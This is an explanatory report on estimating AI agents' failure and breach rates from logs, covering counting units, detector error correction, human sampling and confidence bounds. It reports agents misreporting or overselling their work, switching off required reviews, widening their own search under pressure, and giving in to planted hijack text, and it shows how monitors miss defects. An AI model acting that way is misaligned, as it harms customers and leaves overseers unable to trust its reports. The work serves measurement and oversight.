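# Estimating the Failure Rates of AI Agents from Operational Logs and Validating the Estimates on Held-Out Data

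## What is an AI agent's failure rate, and what do logs record?

An AI agent is a computer system, today usually built around a large language model, that works on a task over several steps by calling tools and acting on the results. A tool is any program the agent can run, such as a database search, a payment function or an email sender. Companies use agents to answer customers, write software and prepare reports. An agent's failure rate is the share of its work that goes wrong. The organisation that runs the agent, called its operator, needs to know this rate to decide how much money and access to give the agent and how closely to supervise it.

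The evidence for an agent's failure rate comes from operational logs, which record the inputs, tool calls, tool results, messages and times of its real work. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides a log into inputs (instructions, available tools), execution (the loop of decisions, tool calls and results) and outputs (the final answer and its grade). This division was meant for benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks where a grader scores every run. Real work seldom has a grader, so an operational log shows what the agent did but usually not whether it was right, and someone has to judge that afterwards.

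### One episode, step by step

The usual unit for counting failures is the episode, which is one task or session from start to finish. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) includes the log of one episode from a food-delivery agent that answers customers in Saudi Arabia. The log has fifteen entries over five and a half minutes. If the agent's lookup tool finds no selected order, its rules allow it only to ask the customer to pick one. If the customer says that the current order is the wrong one, the agent must ask for the right one and not reuse the old result.

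The customer wrote that the company had taken the money but never confirmed the order. The agent loaded its refund instructions and called the lookup tool, which returned nothing, so it asked the customer to choose an order. The app suggested a delivered order from Merchant B. The customer answered that the order came from Merchant A. The agent called the lookup tool again, received the Merchant B order, fetched its details and reported that it had arrived and had no refund request. The customer objected that the order was a new one, for desserts from Merchant A. The agent acknowledged this, but the confirmation card under its reply still showed the Merchant B order, and the customer pressed "confirm". The agent then treated the Merchant B order as the right one and sent the customer to a human specialist without ever checking the dessert order.

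Jiang and colleagues compare this with a second refund inquiry from the same day that looks about as bad, with a frustrated customer, no refund status, and a card from the wrong merchant. A separate AI model inspected both and judged the second one correct, because the lookup tool had returned no order every time and asking was the only action the rules allowed. The two cases differed in their tool results, which neither customer could see.

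Logs vary in how much of this they include. A sample record in *Agentic process evidence* (2026) contains the agent's version, the exact model behind it, a digital fingerprint of the policy file, and start and end times. The fingerprint matters because policies change. Jiang and colleagues judge each failure against the policy in force when it happened, and an operator can do this only if the log identifies that policy.

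### Failures, breaches and exposure

A failure is any outcome that does not meet the task's stated requirement. A breach is a failure that also breaks a stated rule or limit, such as a policy, a permission or a contract term. The dessert customer's case was a failure because the customer never learned what had happened to the money. It was also a breach because the agent broke its rules by continuing to use an order that the customer had rejected.

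The breach rate is a simple fraction,

$$r = \frac{B}{E},$$

where $B$ is the number of breaches and $E$ is the exposure: the number of episodes, steps or hours in which a breach could have occurred. Most of the difficulty hides in "could have occurred". *From Evidence to Action* (2026), a study of tool-using agents, counts each episode at most once per measure, however many tool calls it contains, and for some measures admits only those episodes in which the agent attempted a consequential action. An agent that never reached the payment screen had no opportunity to pay wrongly, and including it would flatter the rate.

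The choice of which runs to count can double the measured failure rate. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) planted hazards in an agent's surroundings and recorded whether the planted text reached it. For one model, text meant to hijack the agent reached it in 44% of runs. The hijack succeeded in 10% of all runs and in 22% of the runs where the agent had read the text. The 10% rate estimates how often hijacks will succeed on the same workload, while the 22% rate measures how often the agent gives in to hijacking text it has read. For two other hazards, counting only the runs that the planted text reached would exclude real breaches. The misbehaviour also appeared in 7.1% and 4.7% of the runs that the text never reached, since an agent can pay the wrong party or write to an app outside its remit without the planted text.

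The unit matters as much. Ren and Ahn (2026), in *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation*, counted failed deliveries by a business-analysis agent called SharpInsight. The same failures gave three different rates:

| Unit | Number in the logs | Share with a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Turn (one request and its answer) | 8,537 | 3.6% |
| Session | 4,393 | 5.6% |
| User | 1,136 | 10.3% |

A failure rate per step would be even lower. Turns that the agent answered immediately had 3.31 logged steps on average, so if each failed turn had one faulty step, roughly 1% of steps would be faulty.

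A failure rate means little without its unit, because no fixed formula converts one row of the table into another. The average user took about 7.5 turns. If every user had taken exactly that many, and each turn had failed independently with probability 3.6%, the share of users who saw a failure would have been $1 - 0.964^{7.5}$, or about 24%. The actual share was 10.3%, because some people used the agent far more than others and failures were clustered. The rate per session also depends on session length. Ren and Ahn found a failure in 3.4% of one-turn sessions and 16.7% of those with five turns or more. If customers start holding longer conversations, the rate per session may rise even though the agent is no worse at any single turn.

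### The agent's choice and the faulty record

Breaches that are counted the same way can have quite different causes. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (Voroshilov, 2026) describes a simulation of a Hong Kong asset manager with 38 staff, in which an agent was given a database of 415 invented contacts. The agent had to email quarterly results to contacts who were current clients, qualified as professional investors, and had consented to marketing.

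In ten runs without any pressure, the agent did what its operator asked and searched on all three conditions at its first step. Each run still produced between one and five breaches, about a tenth of the recipients, because of errors in the database. Some people had duplicate entries, and where these contradicted each other on consent or investor status, the firm could not show that it was entitled to write to them.

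Voroshilov then had a simulated manager complain six times that the mailing reached too few people. When the agent's instructions left out the three conditions, it wrote to people outside the permitted audience in thirteen of fifteen runs. In the worst run, it wrote to 220 people, of whom fourteen were eligible. When the instructions included the conditions, it wrote to ineligible people in two or four of fifteen runs (the paper gives both figures). In these runs, the agent had widened its own search. Voroshilov classifies clumsy execution separately, such as putting fifty clients' addresses in one visible field.

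The cause of an unlawful email makes no difference to the person who receives it, so a breach rate should count breaches from every cause. Separating the causes matters for choosing a remedy, since a better model will not repair a contradictory database. This is harder in real logs than in a simulation whose author planted the contradictions. In the dessert case, the lookup tool kept returning the old order, so the wrong card reflected the state of the software as well as the agent's decision. Jiang and colleagues try to separate the two by replaying an episode with the model, the instructions or the tools changed one at a time, and they keep the label "unknown" where the replays do not settle the cause.

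### Why a test score is not an operational rate

Thirteen runs in fifteen is 87%, and it would be a mistake to carry that figure into a real office. Voroshilov calls the result "an existence proof, not a prevalence estimate". The manager's six messages were there to find out whether the agent could breach, and difficult tests in general over-represent the situations in which agents go wrong. What an operator experiences is a mixture,

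$$r_{\text{operational}} = w\,r_{\text{hard}} + (1-w)\,r_{\text{ordinary}},$$

where $w$ is the share of real work that resembles the test. Suppose that the agent breaches by its own choice in 87% of pressured tasks and never otherwise (ten clean runs cannot prove "never", but take it for the sake of the sum). If one real task in a hundred involves such pressure, the operational rate is 0.87%; if one in ten does, it is 8.7%. The test supplies $r_{\text{hard}}$. It contains no information about $w$, which has to come from logs of real work.

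Ordinary benchmarks have a different weakness, because a pass rate doesn't show how the agent reached its result. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that an average success rate cannot distinguish an agent that always fails on the same tasks from one that fails at random. Their measure of consistency takes the success rate $p$ on each task over repeated runs and averages $(2p-1)^2$ across tasks. An agent that always solves four tasks in five and never solves the fifth scores 1, while an agent that solves every task four times in five scores 0.36. Both have a pass rate of 80%, but only the first agent fails on predictable tasks, which an operator can avoid giving it. Rabanser and colleagues ran fifteen models five times on each task and found low consistency of outcomes in all of them. A pass rate also doesn't show how serious a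 failure was, since it counts a formatting error the same as a deleted database.

Kirgis and colleagues show that reading logs can reveal faults in a test and differences between agents that pass rates miss. They examined τ-bench Airline, a test in which agents serve simulated airline customers under a written policy, and found that 25 of its 50 tasks were defective: the answer key contradicted the policy, the instructions were ambiguous, or the database or grading was wrong. Without them, the average share of tasks that agents solved in all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. Two older models, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had roughly equal scores on the benchmark, but GPT-4 Turbo violated the policy about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash when customers pressed for something it forbids.

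Pass rates and failure counts sometimes rank two models in opposite orders. The in-house model of Jiang and colleagues completed slightly fewer simulated cases than the GPT-5.4 model it was to replace, but inspection of the logs confirmed faults in 1.97% of its cases, compared with 4.60% for GPT-5.4.

Checking only outcomes can miss failures that are visible in the logs. In Voroshilov's simulation, every email the agent sent had correct figures and proper wording, and a compliance officer reading them one by one would have found nothing wrong. The breach showed only in the searches that had produced the recipient list. Logs give an operator the right evidence, but an AI model reading thousands of them can make errors of its own, so its labels still need checking. Kirgis and colleagues argue that looking for one specific behaviour in a finished log is far easier than acting well over thousands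 of steps. In their own check, however, two AI models flagged 35 and 33 airline tasks as defective, where human review had settled on 25.

### A refund agent with 20,000 episodes

Most of the arithmetic from here on uses an invented example in which an online retailer runs an agent that handles refund requests. Over six months, the agent's log records 20,000 episodes. Each episode starts when a customer asks for a refund and ends when the agent pays, refuses or hands the case to a human. The written policy allows refunds within fourteen days of purchase, with a few exceptions. In this example, a breach is a refund paid against policy. It is also a failure if a customer deserved a refund and did not get one, but that does not count as a breach here.

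The agent could have paid in every episode, so the exposure is all 20,000 episodes. An episode counts as one breach however many wrongful payments it contains, so 20 breaching episodes would give a breach rate of 0.1%. In the customer-service test that Rabanser and colleagues ran, wrong charges and refunds were the most common kind of violation for every model. The retailer's log has no column marked "breach", so the retailer needs a detector, which is a rule, a model or a person that labels each episode as a breach or not and sometimes gets it wrong.

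### Calibration, held-out data and blind validation

Most detectors have parameters that someone must set. Suppose an AI model gives each refund episode a suspicion score between 0 and 1. The retailer has to choose the score above which an episode counts as a breach, and a lower threshold will produce a higher breach rate from the same log. Such parameters can be thresholds, weights or transition probabilities (the chances of moving from one step of a task to the next). Calibration means setting them to fit recorded data, and the calibrator is the person or team that does it.

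A threshold usually performs better on the episodes used to choose it than on new ones. The calibrator therefore tests the estimate on held-out data, which are not used to build or calibrate it. The retailer might choose its threshold on the earlier months and keep the last ones for testing. Blind validation is stricter because the calibrator must also fix the predictions before seeing the outcomes. Without that condition, a calibrator can see a disappointing result, adjust the threshold and test again on the same months, which makes them calibration data.

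Ren and Ahn wanted an alarm that would sound when a new version of SharpInsight performed worse than the old one. To measure how often it would sound falsely, they randomly divided the agent's users into two halves, 4,000 times over, and compared the halves. The halves differed only by chance, so any alarm was false. A simple statistical test raised at least one false alarm in 98% of the splits. Ren and Ahn then set the alarm's thresholds on half of the splits and tested them on the rest, where the false alarm rate fell to 4.5%, below their 5% target. The test is useful but limited because all 4,000 splits reshuffle the same 1,136 people, so it gives little assurance about new users.

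From here on, "calibration" means fitting to recorded data. Forecasters use the word differently, calling a forecast calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Rabanser and colleagues use it in this second sense, in which an agent that reports 80% confidence should succeed 80% of the time. Likewise, if a model assigns a 2% chance of breach to each of 1,000 refund episodes, about 20 of them should turn out to be breaches. This report calls that property "calibrated probabilities". A detector carefully fitted to the spring's logs can still produce probabilities that don't match the frequencies observed in the autumn.

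## How are breaches found and counted in logs?

The refund retailer can label its 20,000 episodes by testing the tool calls against fixed rules, looking for customer objections, paying people to read the episodes, or having a language model read them. Each detector misses some breaches and flags some clean episodes, so the share of episodes it flags can differ from the breach rate. An operator can correct that share only if it knows how often the detector makes each kind of error.

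### Fixed rules over tool calls

A fixed rule is a piece of code that checks recorded tool calls against the policy. For the refund agent, a rule could flag every payment made more than fourteen days after the purchase. Such a rule takes little compute, gives the same answer every time and can be run on the whole log. It works only if the log contains the relevant facts and code can test them. An exception to the fourteen-day limit that depended on what the customer wrote about a damaged parcel, for example, would be hard to test in code.

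Rules can find faults that a check of the final outcome misses. In *Near-Miss*, Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues (2026) looked for agents that skipped a required step and still reached the right result. In one case, a customer asks to cancel a flight and says they booked it that morning. The policy allows cancellation within 24 hours of booking, and the agent cancels without looking up the booking date. The customer is telling the truth, so the final database is correct.

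The detector uses guard code that a language model writes from the airline's policy document. For every tool call that changes a record, the detector replays the guard for that call. When the guard needs a fact, such as the booking date, the detector searches the earlier part of the log for a call that returned it. If there is none, the agent acted without knowing whether the policy allowed the action.

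Rabinovich and colleagues ran six models 200 times each on a corrected version of the simulated airline test. Near-misses made up 4 to 8.5% of all runs, and 8 to 17% of the runs in which the agent changed a record, which is the better measure of exposure. The outcome of a near-miss meets the requirement, so it is not a breach as defined above, but the same shortcut produces a breach when a customer lies about the date.

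To test the detector, one of the researchers labelled about 400 runs by hand. For the agent built on Claude Sonnet 4, the hand labels gave a near-miss rate of 7%. Four versions of the detector gave these results on the same agent, where precision is the share of flags that are correct:

| Detector | Reported rate | Precision | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search code written by GPT-5.1-Codex | 17% | 0.41 | 1.00 |
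| Search code written by Claude Sonnet 4 | 7% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex reading the log directly | 5% | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 reading the log directly | 7% | 0.78 | 0.78 |

The code from GPT-5.1-Codex caught every near-miss, but its estimate was still more than double the true rate because it often failed to find lookups that were in the log. Claude Sonnet 4 read the log directly and got the rate right, even though more than a fifth of its flags were wrong, because its false alarms happened to equal its misses. These errors would not have cancelled out on a log with fewer near-misses, so a correct total is weak evidence that a detector works.

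Rules also cover only what somebody thought of in advance. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, describes a personal-assistant agent that ran under 827 automatic checks. Wu reviewed fifteen incidents and found that the checks already in force could not have fully caught any of them, though they would have given partial warning of two. In twelve of the incidents, nobody had considered checking that aspect of the system. Rules can also stop working without anyone noticing. Because of a mislabelled field, 67 checks ran empty code for months and reported a pass every time. Wu discovered this while breaking the system to see whether a new check would fire. An operator can test its own rules in a similar way, by planting a known breach in a copy of its log.

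### User corrections

Users often object when an agent goes wrong, and the log records their objections. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used these objections to find failures in 20,574 real sessions between developers and coding agents, from 1,639 software projects. GPT-5.4 read each session and extracted 29,896 incidents in which the agent departed from what the developer had asked for or meant and the developer pushed back. In a second pass, the model rejected incidents that the quoted evidence did not support, such as those where the agent might have done the supposedly missing work outside the log, leaving 16,118. Two experts examined 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine. They also rated how completely the method had covered 30 sessions, giving an average score of 1.77 out of 2.

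Developers pushed back against 0.132 incidents per message they sent in a code editor and 0.051 per message on the command line. In 38% of incidents the agent had violated an explicit constraint, which is the category closest to a breach. In 23% it had misreported its own work, typically by announcing success too early. In about 90% of incidents, the only harm to the developer was wasted effort and lost trust. The overall rate per message fell between February 2025 and April 2026, but violated constraints made up a growing share of incidents, which an operator watching only the total could miss.

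The count depends heavily on the instructions to the model. When Tang and colleagues removed the list of typical errors from the second pass's instructions, the model kept 74% of the candidates instead of 56%. They read 30 of the newly accepted incidents and found that 27 were false.

Counting user objections misses any failure that users put up with silently. A developer who fixes a small bug by hand leaves no complaint in the log, and Tang and colleagues point out that this makes some kinds of failure much more visible than others. The method would be nearly useless for the refund agent, because customers have no reason to object to a refund that breaks policy and may object loudly to a correct refusal.

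### Human review

Researchers usually measure other detectors against labels from human readers. At five minutes an episode, reading the retailer's whole log would take almost 1,700 hours. Readers also miss defects and raise false alarms. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, had two people separately read 80 test conversations with an agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore, without seeing the automatic verdicts. One flagged 15 conversations and the other 9, with 8 in common, and seven of the eight disagreements were real defects that one reader had missed. In a larger batch, a second reviewer tried to refute each of 147 findings and confirmed only 85.

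These mistakes affect every later calculation. If readers miss the subtle breaches, a detector that also misses them will appear more sensitive than it is, and the corrected rate will be too low.

### Language-model judges

A language model can read a whole log at a small fraction of the cost. In one project, researchers had Claude Opus 5 read 8,600 real coding-agent transcripts, some from the public SWE-chat collection, which Tang and colleagues also used, and the rest from the researchers' own work. They were looking for two behaviours. In overselling, the agent describes its work as more complete or better tested than the log supports. In monitor evasion, the agent weakens or skips a review of its own work without permission, for instance by switching off a required approval just before merging its code.

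The researchers wrote a step-by-step procedure for each behaviour and revised it on 100 randomly chosen sessions. They told the judge to call a case severe only on strong evidence of serious consequences or blatant conduct, and a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, argued against the severe verdicts. Severe monitor evasion appeared in 1.9% of sessions and severe overselling in 1.8%.

Tang and colleagues' count of misreported work comes to about 18 incidents per 100 sessions, ten times the figure for severe overselling. The two sets of sessions overlap only partly, but most of the gap probably comes from the definitions, because an agent that claims to be done too early may annoy a developer but seldom causes severe harm. Counting doubtful cases as not severe reduces false alarms but must also miss some severe cases. Many sessions involved no review that the agent could have evaded, and almost half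 of the severe evasion cases came from a single user whose projects had detailed review rules. The evasion rate among sessions where evasion was possible must therefore be higher than the overall rate of 1.9%.

Zhang and colleagues measured how much an automatic judge missed in a coffee-ordering agent already in commercial use. A script generated conversations with the agent, and people then read the transcripts. In one batch the readers found nine recurring problems, and the judge had caught two of them. Over several batches the judge caught about 18%. In a batch of 100 conversations it flagged nothing, while the readers confirmed 23 defects.

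The model behind the check detected more faults than these figures suggest. In 220 conversations it wrote 125 notes about suspected bugs, 114 of which described faults in the shopping cart or the order confirmation. Its scoring form had categories only for intent, brand voice and personalisation, so the model filed 113 of those 114 notes under brand voice. The scores did not affect the pass-or-fail verdict anyway, because the developers had connected the verdict only to crashes and a few hard-coded tests. The one-in-five figure therefore describes the whole pipeline, and a better form might raise it considerably.

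Other defects were hard to catch because the judge had to compare messages to find them. If a customer mentions a dairy allergy halfway through and then says to go ahead anyway, the judge has to check that remark against the drinks already in the cart. The script produced many such conversations on purpose, so the judge would probably catch a larger share of defects in ordinary traffic. Refund episodes are hard to judge for the same reason, since the agent's polite closing message doesn't show whether the payment was due.

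### From the flagged rate to the breach rate

Suppose the retailer's detector flags 300 of the 20,000 refund episodes, or 1.5%. Write $r$ for the true breach rate, $p$ for the flagged rate, and Se and Sp for sensitivity and specificity. Flags come from breaches that the detector catches and from clean episodes that it flags by mistake:

$$p = \text{Se}\cdot r + (1-\text{Sp})(1-r).$$

Collecting the terms in $r$ gives

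$$p = (1-\text{Sp}) + (\text{Se}+\text{Sp}-1)\,r,$$

and solving for $r$ gives

$$r = \frac{p+\text{Sp}-1}{\text{Se}+\text{Sp}-1}.$$

This correction is named after Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 for medical screening tests. The numerator removes the flags that would appear even if the agent never breached. Dividing by the denominator scales up the rest to allow for missed breaches. If Se and Sp sum to 1, the detector flags breaches and clean episodes at the same rate, so the flags contain no information and the denominator is zero.

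With a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.99, the refund agent's breach rate is

$$r = \frac{0.015+0.99-1}{0.80+0.99-1} = \frac{0.005}{0.79} \approx 0.63\%,$$

or about 127 episodes. The detector catches about 101 of these, and the other 199 flags are false alarms. The result reacts violently to small changes in specificity:

| Specificity | Corrected breach rate | Breaches in 20,000 episodes |
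|---|---|---|
| 0.985 | 0% | 0 |
| 0.990 | 0.63% | 127 |
| 0.995 | 1.26% | 252 |

Sensitivity matters much less here. Changing it from 0.80 to 0.70 raises the estimated rate only to 0.72%, and changing it to 0.90 lowers the estimate to 0.56%.

False alarms outnumber missed breaches because clean episodes are far more common than breaches. At a breach rate of 0.63%, there are about 157 clean episodes for every breach, so a detector that wrongly flags 1% of clean episodes produces more than 1.5 false alarms per breach. The number of false alarms grows with the size of the log and can exceed the total number of breaches, which is the most a detector can miss.

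*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem at the image-sharing site Pinterest, where a language model labels a daily sample of posts. If one view in a thousand goes to a forbidden post and the model wrongly flags one harmless post in a thousand, about half of the measured violations are false. Dobi and colleagues therefore tune the model mainly to avoid false alarms, and distrust a sudden rise in violations until they have relabelled the posts and had experts check the most influential ones. They publish the uncorrected rate, and apply the Rogan-Gladen correction when the false-alarm rate exceeds about a tenth of that uncorrected rate. The retailer's detector is far above this threshold, because it flags 1.5% of all episodes and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones.

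Measuring specificity well enough takes many labels. A person who read 1,000 clean refund episodes would expect to find ten false alarms, but by chance the count would be five or fewer, or fifteen or more, about 15% of the time. With five false alarms, the retailer would estimate a specificity of 0.995 and a breach rate of 1.26%. With fifteen, it would estimate a specificity of 0.985 and no breaches. With more than fifteen, the formula gives a negative rate. Reporting a negative rate as zero would be misleading, because it means only that false alarms could account for every flag.

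Labels for such a test are scarce outside the operator's organisation. *MALT* (2025), from the AI evaluation organisation METR, is a public collection of 10,919 agent transcripts on software and research tasks. METR released it because researchers had few labelled incidents on which to test their monitors. A sensitivity measured on these transcripts applies to the retailer only if the detector recognises wrongful refunds equally well, which the retailer would have to check.

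### When the detector flags nothing

The formula fails for the coffee-ordering agent's batch of 100 conversations, in which people had confirmed 23 defects. The flagged rate was zero, so the numerator becomes $\text{Sp}-1$, which is at most zero, and the corrected rate is therefore zero or negative. Multiplying the flagged rate by five, to allow for a detector that catches one defect in five, also gives zero.

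An absence of flags is informative if the detector has been shown to flag breaches. If a detector with a proven sensitivity of 0.80 flags nothing in 20,000 episodes, that is good evidence that breaches are rare. The coffee company's check could fail a conversation only for a crash or a hard-coded test, so its sensitivity to a wrong cart was effectively zero. With Se equal to 0 and Sp equal to 1, the formula becomes 0/0, so the absence of flags is compatible with any breach rate, and estimating the rate requires labels from another source.

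Zhang and colleagues give an example of how much a check can undercount defects when it does flag something. If the check flags 10% of cases and has a sensitivity near 0.2, between 29% and 56% of cases would be defective, depending on the specificity. These figures are only rough, because they had not measured the specificity and the correction needs the sensitivity and the flagged rate in the same unit. Their sensitivity is for recurring problems, while the flagged rate is for conversations.

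### Combining a human sample with machine labels

Prediction-powered inference is a more recent method that does not need sensitivity or specificity. A person labels a random sample of the operator's own log, the detector labels everything, and the sample shows how far off the detector's rate is on average. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, write the estimate as

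$$\hat r = \hat p - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(\hat y_j - y_j),$$

where $\hat p$ is the flagged rate among the episodes that nobody read, $m$ is the number that a person did read, and $\hat y_j$ and $y_j$ are the detector's and the person's labels for episode $j$ (1 for a breach, 0 for a clean episode).

Suppose a reviewer reads 2,000 randomly chosen refund episodes and finds 13 breaches, a rate of 0.65%. The detector had flagged 32 of the same episodes (1.60%), which included 10 of the 13 breaches and 22 episodes without a breach. It overstated the rate by 0.95 percentage points. Among the other 18,000 episodes, it flagged 268 (1.49%). Subtracting 0.95 points gives an estimated breach rate of 0.54% for those episodes.

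An improved version, PPI++, starts from the human sample and lets the detector adjust it:

$$\hat r = \bar y + \lambda\,(\hat p - \hat p_{\text{sample}}).$$

Here $\bar y$ is the breach rate in the human sample, $\hat p_{\text{sample}}$ is the detector's rate in that sample, and $\lambda$ determines how much weight the detector gets. At $\lambda = 0$ the detector has no influence, and at $\lambda = 1$ the formula reduces to the plain method. Chen and colleagues derive the value of $\lambda$ that makes the estimate most precise, which is about 0.30 for the refund detector.

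Their variance formulas allow a comparison of the methods on the same 2,000 human labels. The last column gives the standard error, which is the typical size of the error due to chance, for a detector with the sensitivity of 0.80 and specificity of 0.99 assumed above:

| Method | Estimated breach rate | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Human sample alone | 0.65% | 0.18 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 0.50% | 0.32 |
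| Prediction-powered inference | 0.54% | 0.25 |
| PPI++ with $\lambda = 0.30$ | 0.62% | 0.15 |

Chen and colleagues prove that prediction-powered inference is more precise than Rogan-Gladen in large samples, and that PPI++ with the best $\lambda$ reaches the highest precision possible in this setting. The formulas are only approximate with 13 breaches, but the ranking of the methods is still useful. The retailer would get a more precise estimate by ignoring its detector than by using either of the simpler corrections. The detector is wrong on about 1.1% of episodes and breaches occur in only 0.6%, so estimating its mistakes from a small sample adds more noise than the 18,000 machine labels remove. PPI++ gives the detector little weight and gains about as much precision as 30% more human labels would.

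The methods also rest on different assumptions. Rogan-Gladen requires the detector's sensitivity and specificity to be the same in the new log as in the data used to measure them. If that holds, the labelled episodes can come from an older log, include an unusually high share of breaches, and be reused for later logs. Prediction-powered inference requires no assumption about how the detector errs, but the human-labelled sample must be drawn at random from the log in question. Picking out the interesting episodes instead biases the estimate, and each new log needs a new sample.

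Reusing old error rates saves the expense of new labels but can lead to wrong conclusions. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) used language models to judge two other models' answers to biology questions from an academic test. For one judge, $\text{Se}+\text{Sp}-1$ was 0.38 on the answers of Qwen 2.5 7B and only 0.09 on those of Gemma 3 12B. The Rogan-Gladen formula divides by this quantity, so the smaller it is, the more a mismatch in the error rates distorts the estimate. Corrections that used one set of error rates for both models could indicate with high confidence that the worse model was better. A retailer runs the same risk if it replaces the model behind its refund agent but keeps the old error rates for its detector.

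### Reading the suspicious episodes more often

A random sample of 1,000 refund episodes would contain only about six breaches, so most of the reading would go to clean cases. The retailer can do better by reading more of the episodes that look suspicious, as long as it knows each episode's chance of selection and corrects for it. If episode $i$ had a probability $\pi_i$ of entering the sample $S$, the estimate for a log of $N$ episodes is

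$$\hat r = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i \in S}\frac{y_i}{\pi_i}.$$

An episode with a one-in-twenty chance of selection counts twenty times, because it stands for nineteen similar ones that nobody read.

Suppose the retailer reads all 300 flagged episodes and a random 700 of the 19,700 others. The flagged group contains 101 breaches, each with a weight of 1. Each unflagged episode in the sample has a weight of 19,700/700, or about 28. If the reviewer finds one breach among the 700, the estimated total is 101 + 28 = 129 breaches, a rate of 0.65%. The standard error is about 0.13 percentage points, compared with 0.25 for 1,000 episodes chosen at random. The detector's false alarms do not inflate the count, because a person reads every flagged episode.

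The sample still has to include unflagged episodes, because without them the estimate would be 0.51% however many breaches the detector had missed. Most of the remaining uncertainty also comes from these episodes. The estimate would be 0.51% if none of the 700 contained a breach and 0.79% if two did.

Dobi and colleagues have used such a design at Pinterest every day for more than a year. A post's chance of selection rises with its number of views and with a risk score from another model, and a small constant lets posts without a score enter the sample too. The score is used only for selection, not as a label. This design increased the share of violating posts in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11 compared with sampling by views alone.

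Sampling suspicious posts too heavily can make the estimate less precise. In a simulation, Dobi and colleagues raised the risk score to higher powers, which concentrated the sample further on suspicious posts. Using the plain score narrowed the range of uncertainty by about 46%, and squaring it helped a little more. With the fourth power, the range was almost three times as wide as with the plain score, because a violation with a low score was then very unlikely to enter the sample and received a very large weight when it did. Making the score much less accurate did less damage, since the estimates stayed correct on average and the uncertainty grew by 63%.

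### Failures nobody noticed

Many operators have only a list of incidents that someone noticed, not a sample. Wu documented 22 such incidents in the personal-assistant agent over eight weeks. Each went undetected for between 13 hours and 60 days while the automatic checks reported no problem, and a person reading the agent's output discovered about 70% of them. The list omits failures that nobody has noticed yet, so dividing 22 by the exposure would give the rate of noticed failures, which could be far below the true failure rate.

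Delays in discovering failures also distort comparisons over time. If some failures take two months to discover, the most recent two months will look better than earlier ones, even if the agent has not changed.

Some of the incidents produced output that looked normal. In one, a malformed character caused a series of errors, and the agent's language model received the error messages in place of news items. The model wrote a confident analysis of a crisis at the software platform Hugging Face, and the system sent it to the user as a routine digest. In another, a backup failed for 60 days while the diagnostic tools lacked permission to inspect it. They returned empty results, which the system recorded as normal. A log should therefore record "checked and clean" separately from "could not check", because merging them counts unexamined episodes as clean.

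The overlap between two independent searches gives a rough estimate of how many breaches both missed. Suppose two reviewers separately read the same 2,000 refund episodes, and one finds 12 breaches and the other 10, with 8 in common. The second reviewer found two thirds of the first reviewer's breaches. If the second reviewer also found two thirds of all breaches, there are 15 in total. Together the reviewers found 14, so they both missed one. The calculation assumes that the second reviewer is as likely to find a breach the first missed as one the first found. In practice, both reviewers tend to miss the subtle breaches, so the true total is probably higher.

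Rereading the log cannot reveal a breach that left no trace in it. For example, if the order database gave the agent a wrong purchase date, the log will show a properly checked refund within the limit. To find such cases, the retailer has to compare a random sample of episodes with records the agent did not use, such as the payment provider's receipts.

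## How certain is a rate when breaches are few or absent?

If a reviewer reads 2,000 random refund episodes and finds 12 breaches, the estimated breach rate is 0.6%. Another 2,000 episodes from the same agent might contain 8 breaches or 17, by chance. When breaches are few, this uncertainty is large compared with the rate. It remains even if every label is correct, as the calculations here assume.

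### The binomial model and the exact interval

Suppose that each of $n$ episodes is a breach with the same probability $r$, whatever happens in the others. The number of breaches $X$ then has a binomial distribution:

$$P(X=k)=\binom{n}{k}r^k(1-r)^{n-k}.$$

The exact interval, which Clopper and Pearson introduced in 1934, consists of the values of $r$ that are reasonably compatible with the observed count. For 12 breaches in 2,000 episodes, the limits of the 95% interval are the solutions of

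$$P(X\ge 12 \mid r_{\text{low}})=0.025,\qquad P(X\le 12\mid r_{\text{high}})=0.025.$$

The solutions are 0.31% and 1.05%. A sample of this size would have less than a 2.5% chance of containing 12 or more breaches if the true rate were below 0.31%, and less than a 2.5% chance of containing 12 or fewer if the true rate were above 1.05%. Over 20,000 episodes, the two limits correspond to about 60 and 210 breaches.

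A common shortcut is to take the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which here gives 0.26% to 0.94%. The upper limit is too low, so the agent looks safer than the data justify. With no breaches, the shortcut fails completely because the standard error is zero and the interval runs from 0% to 0%.

A 95% confidence level means that intervals calculated this way contain the true rate in at least 95% of samples. The intervals account only for error due to chance in the counted episodes. *READY or Not* (2026), for example, tests agents that handle some of 375 held-out cases themselves and pass the rest to human reviewers. It calculates an exact lower bound for the agent's success on the cases it handles, then adds an assumed success rate for the reviewers. It attaches no uncertainty to the assumed rate, so the combined bound is only as reliable as that assumption.

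### No breaches in 600 episodes

Now suppose that the reviewer reads 600 random episodes and finds no breach. An agent with a small breach rate would often produce such a sample too. The probability of 600 clean episodes is $(1-r)^{600}$, and the one-sided 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$(1-r)^{600}=0.05,\qquad r=1-0.05^{1/600}\approx 0.498\%.$$

The same equation yields a rule that needs no calculator. Taking logarithms for a sample of $n$ episodes gives

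$$n\ln(1-r)=\ln 0.05\approx -3.$$

For small $r$, $\ln(1-r)$ is close to $-r$, so

$$r\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

This is the rule of three, which gives 0.5% for 600 episodes and would give 0.015% for 20,000 clean episodes. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

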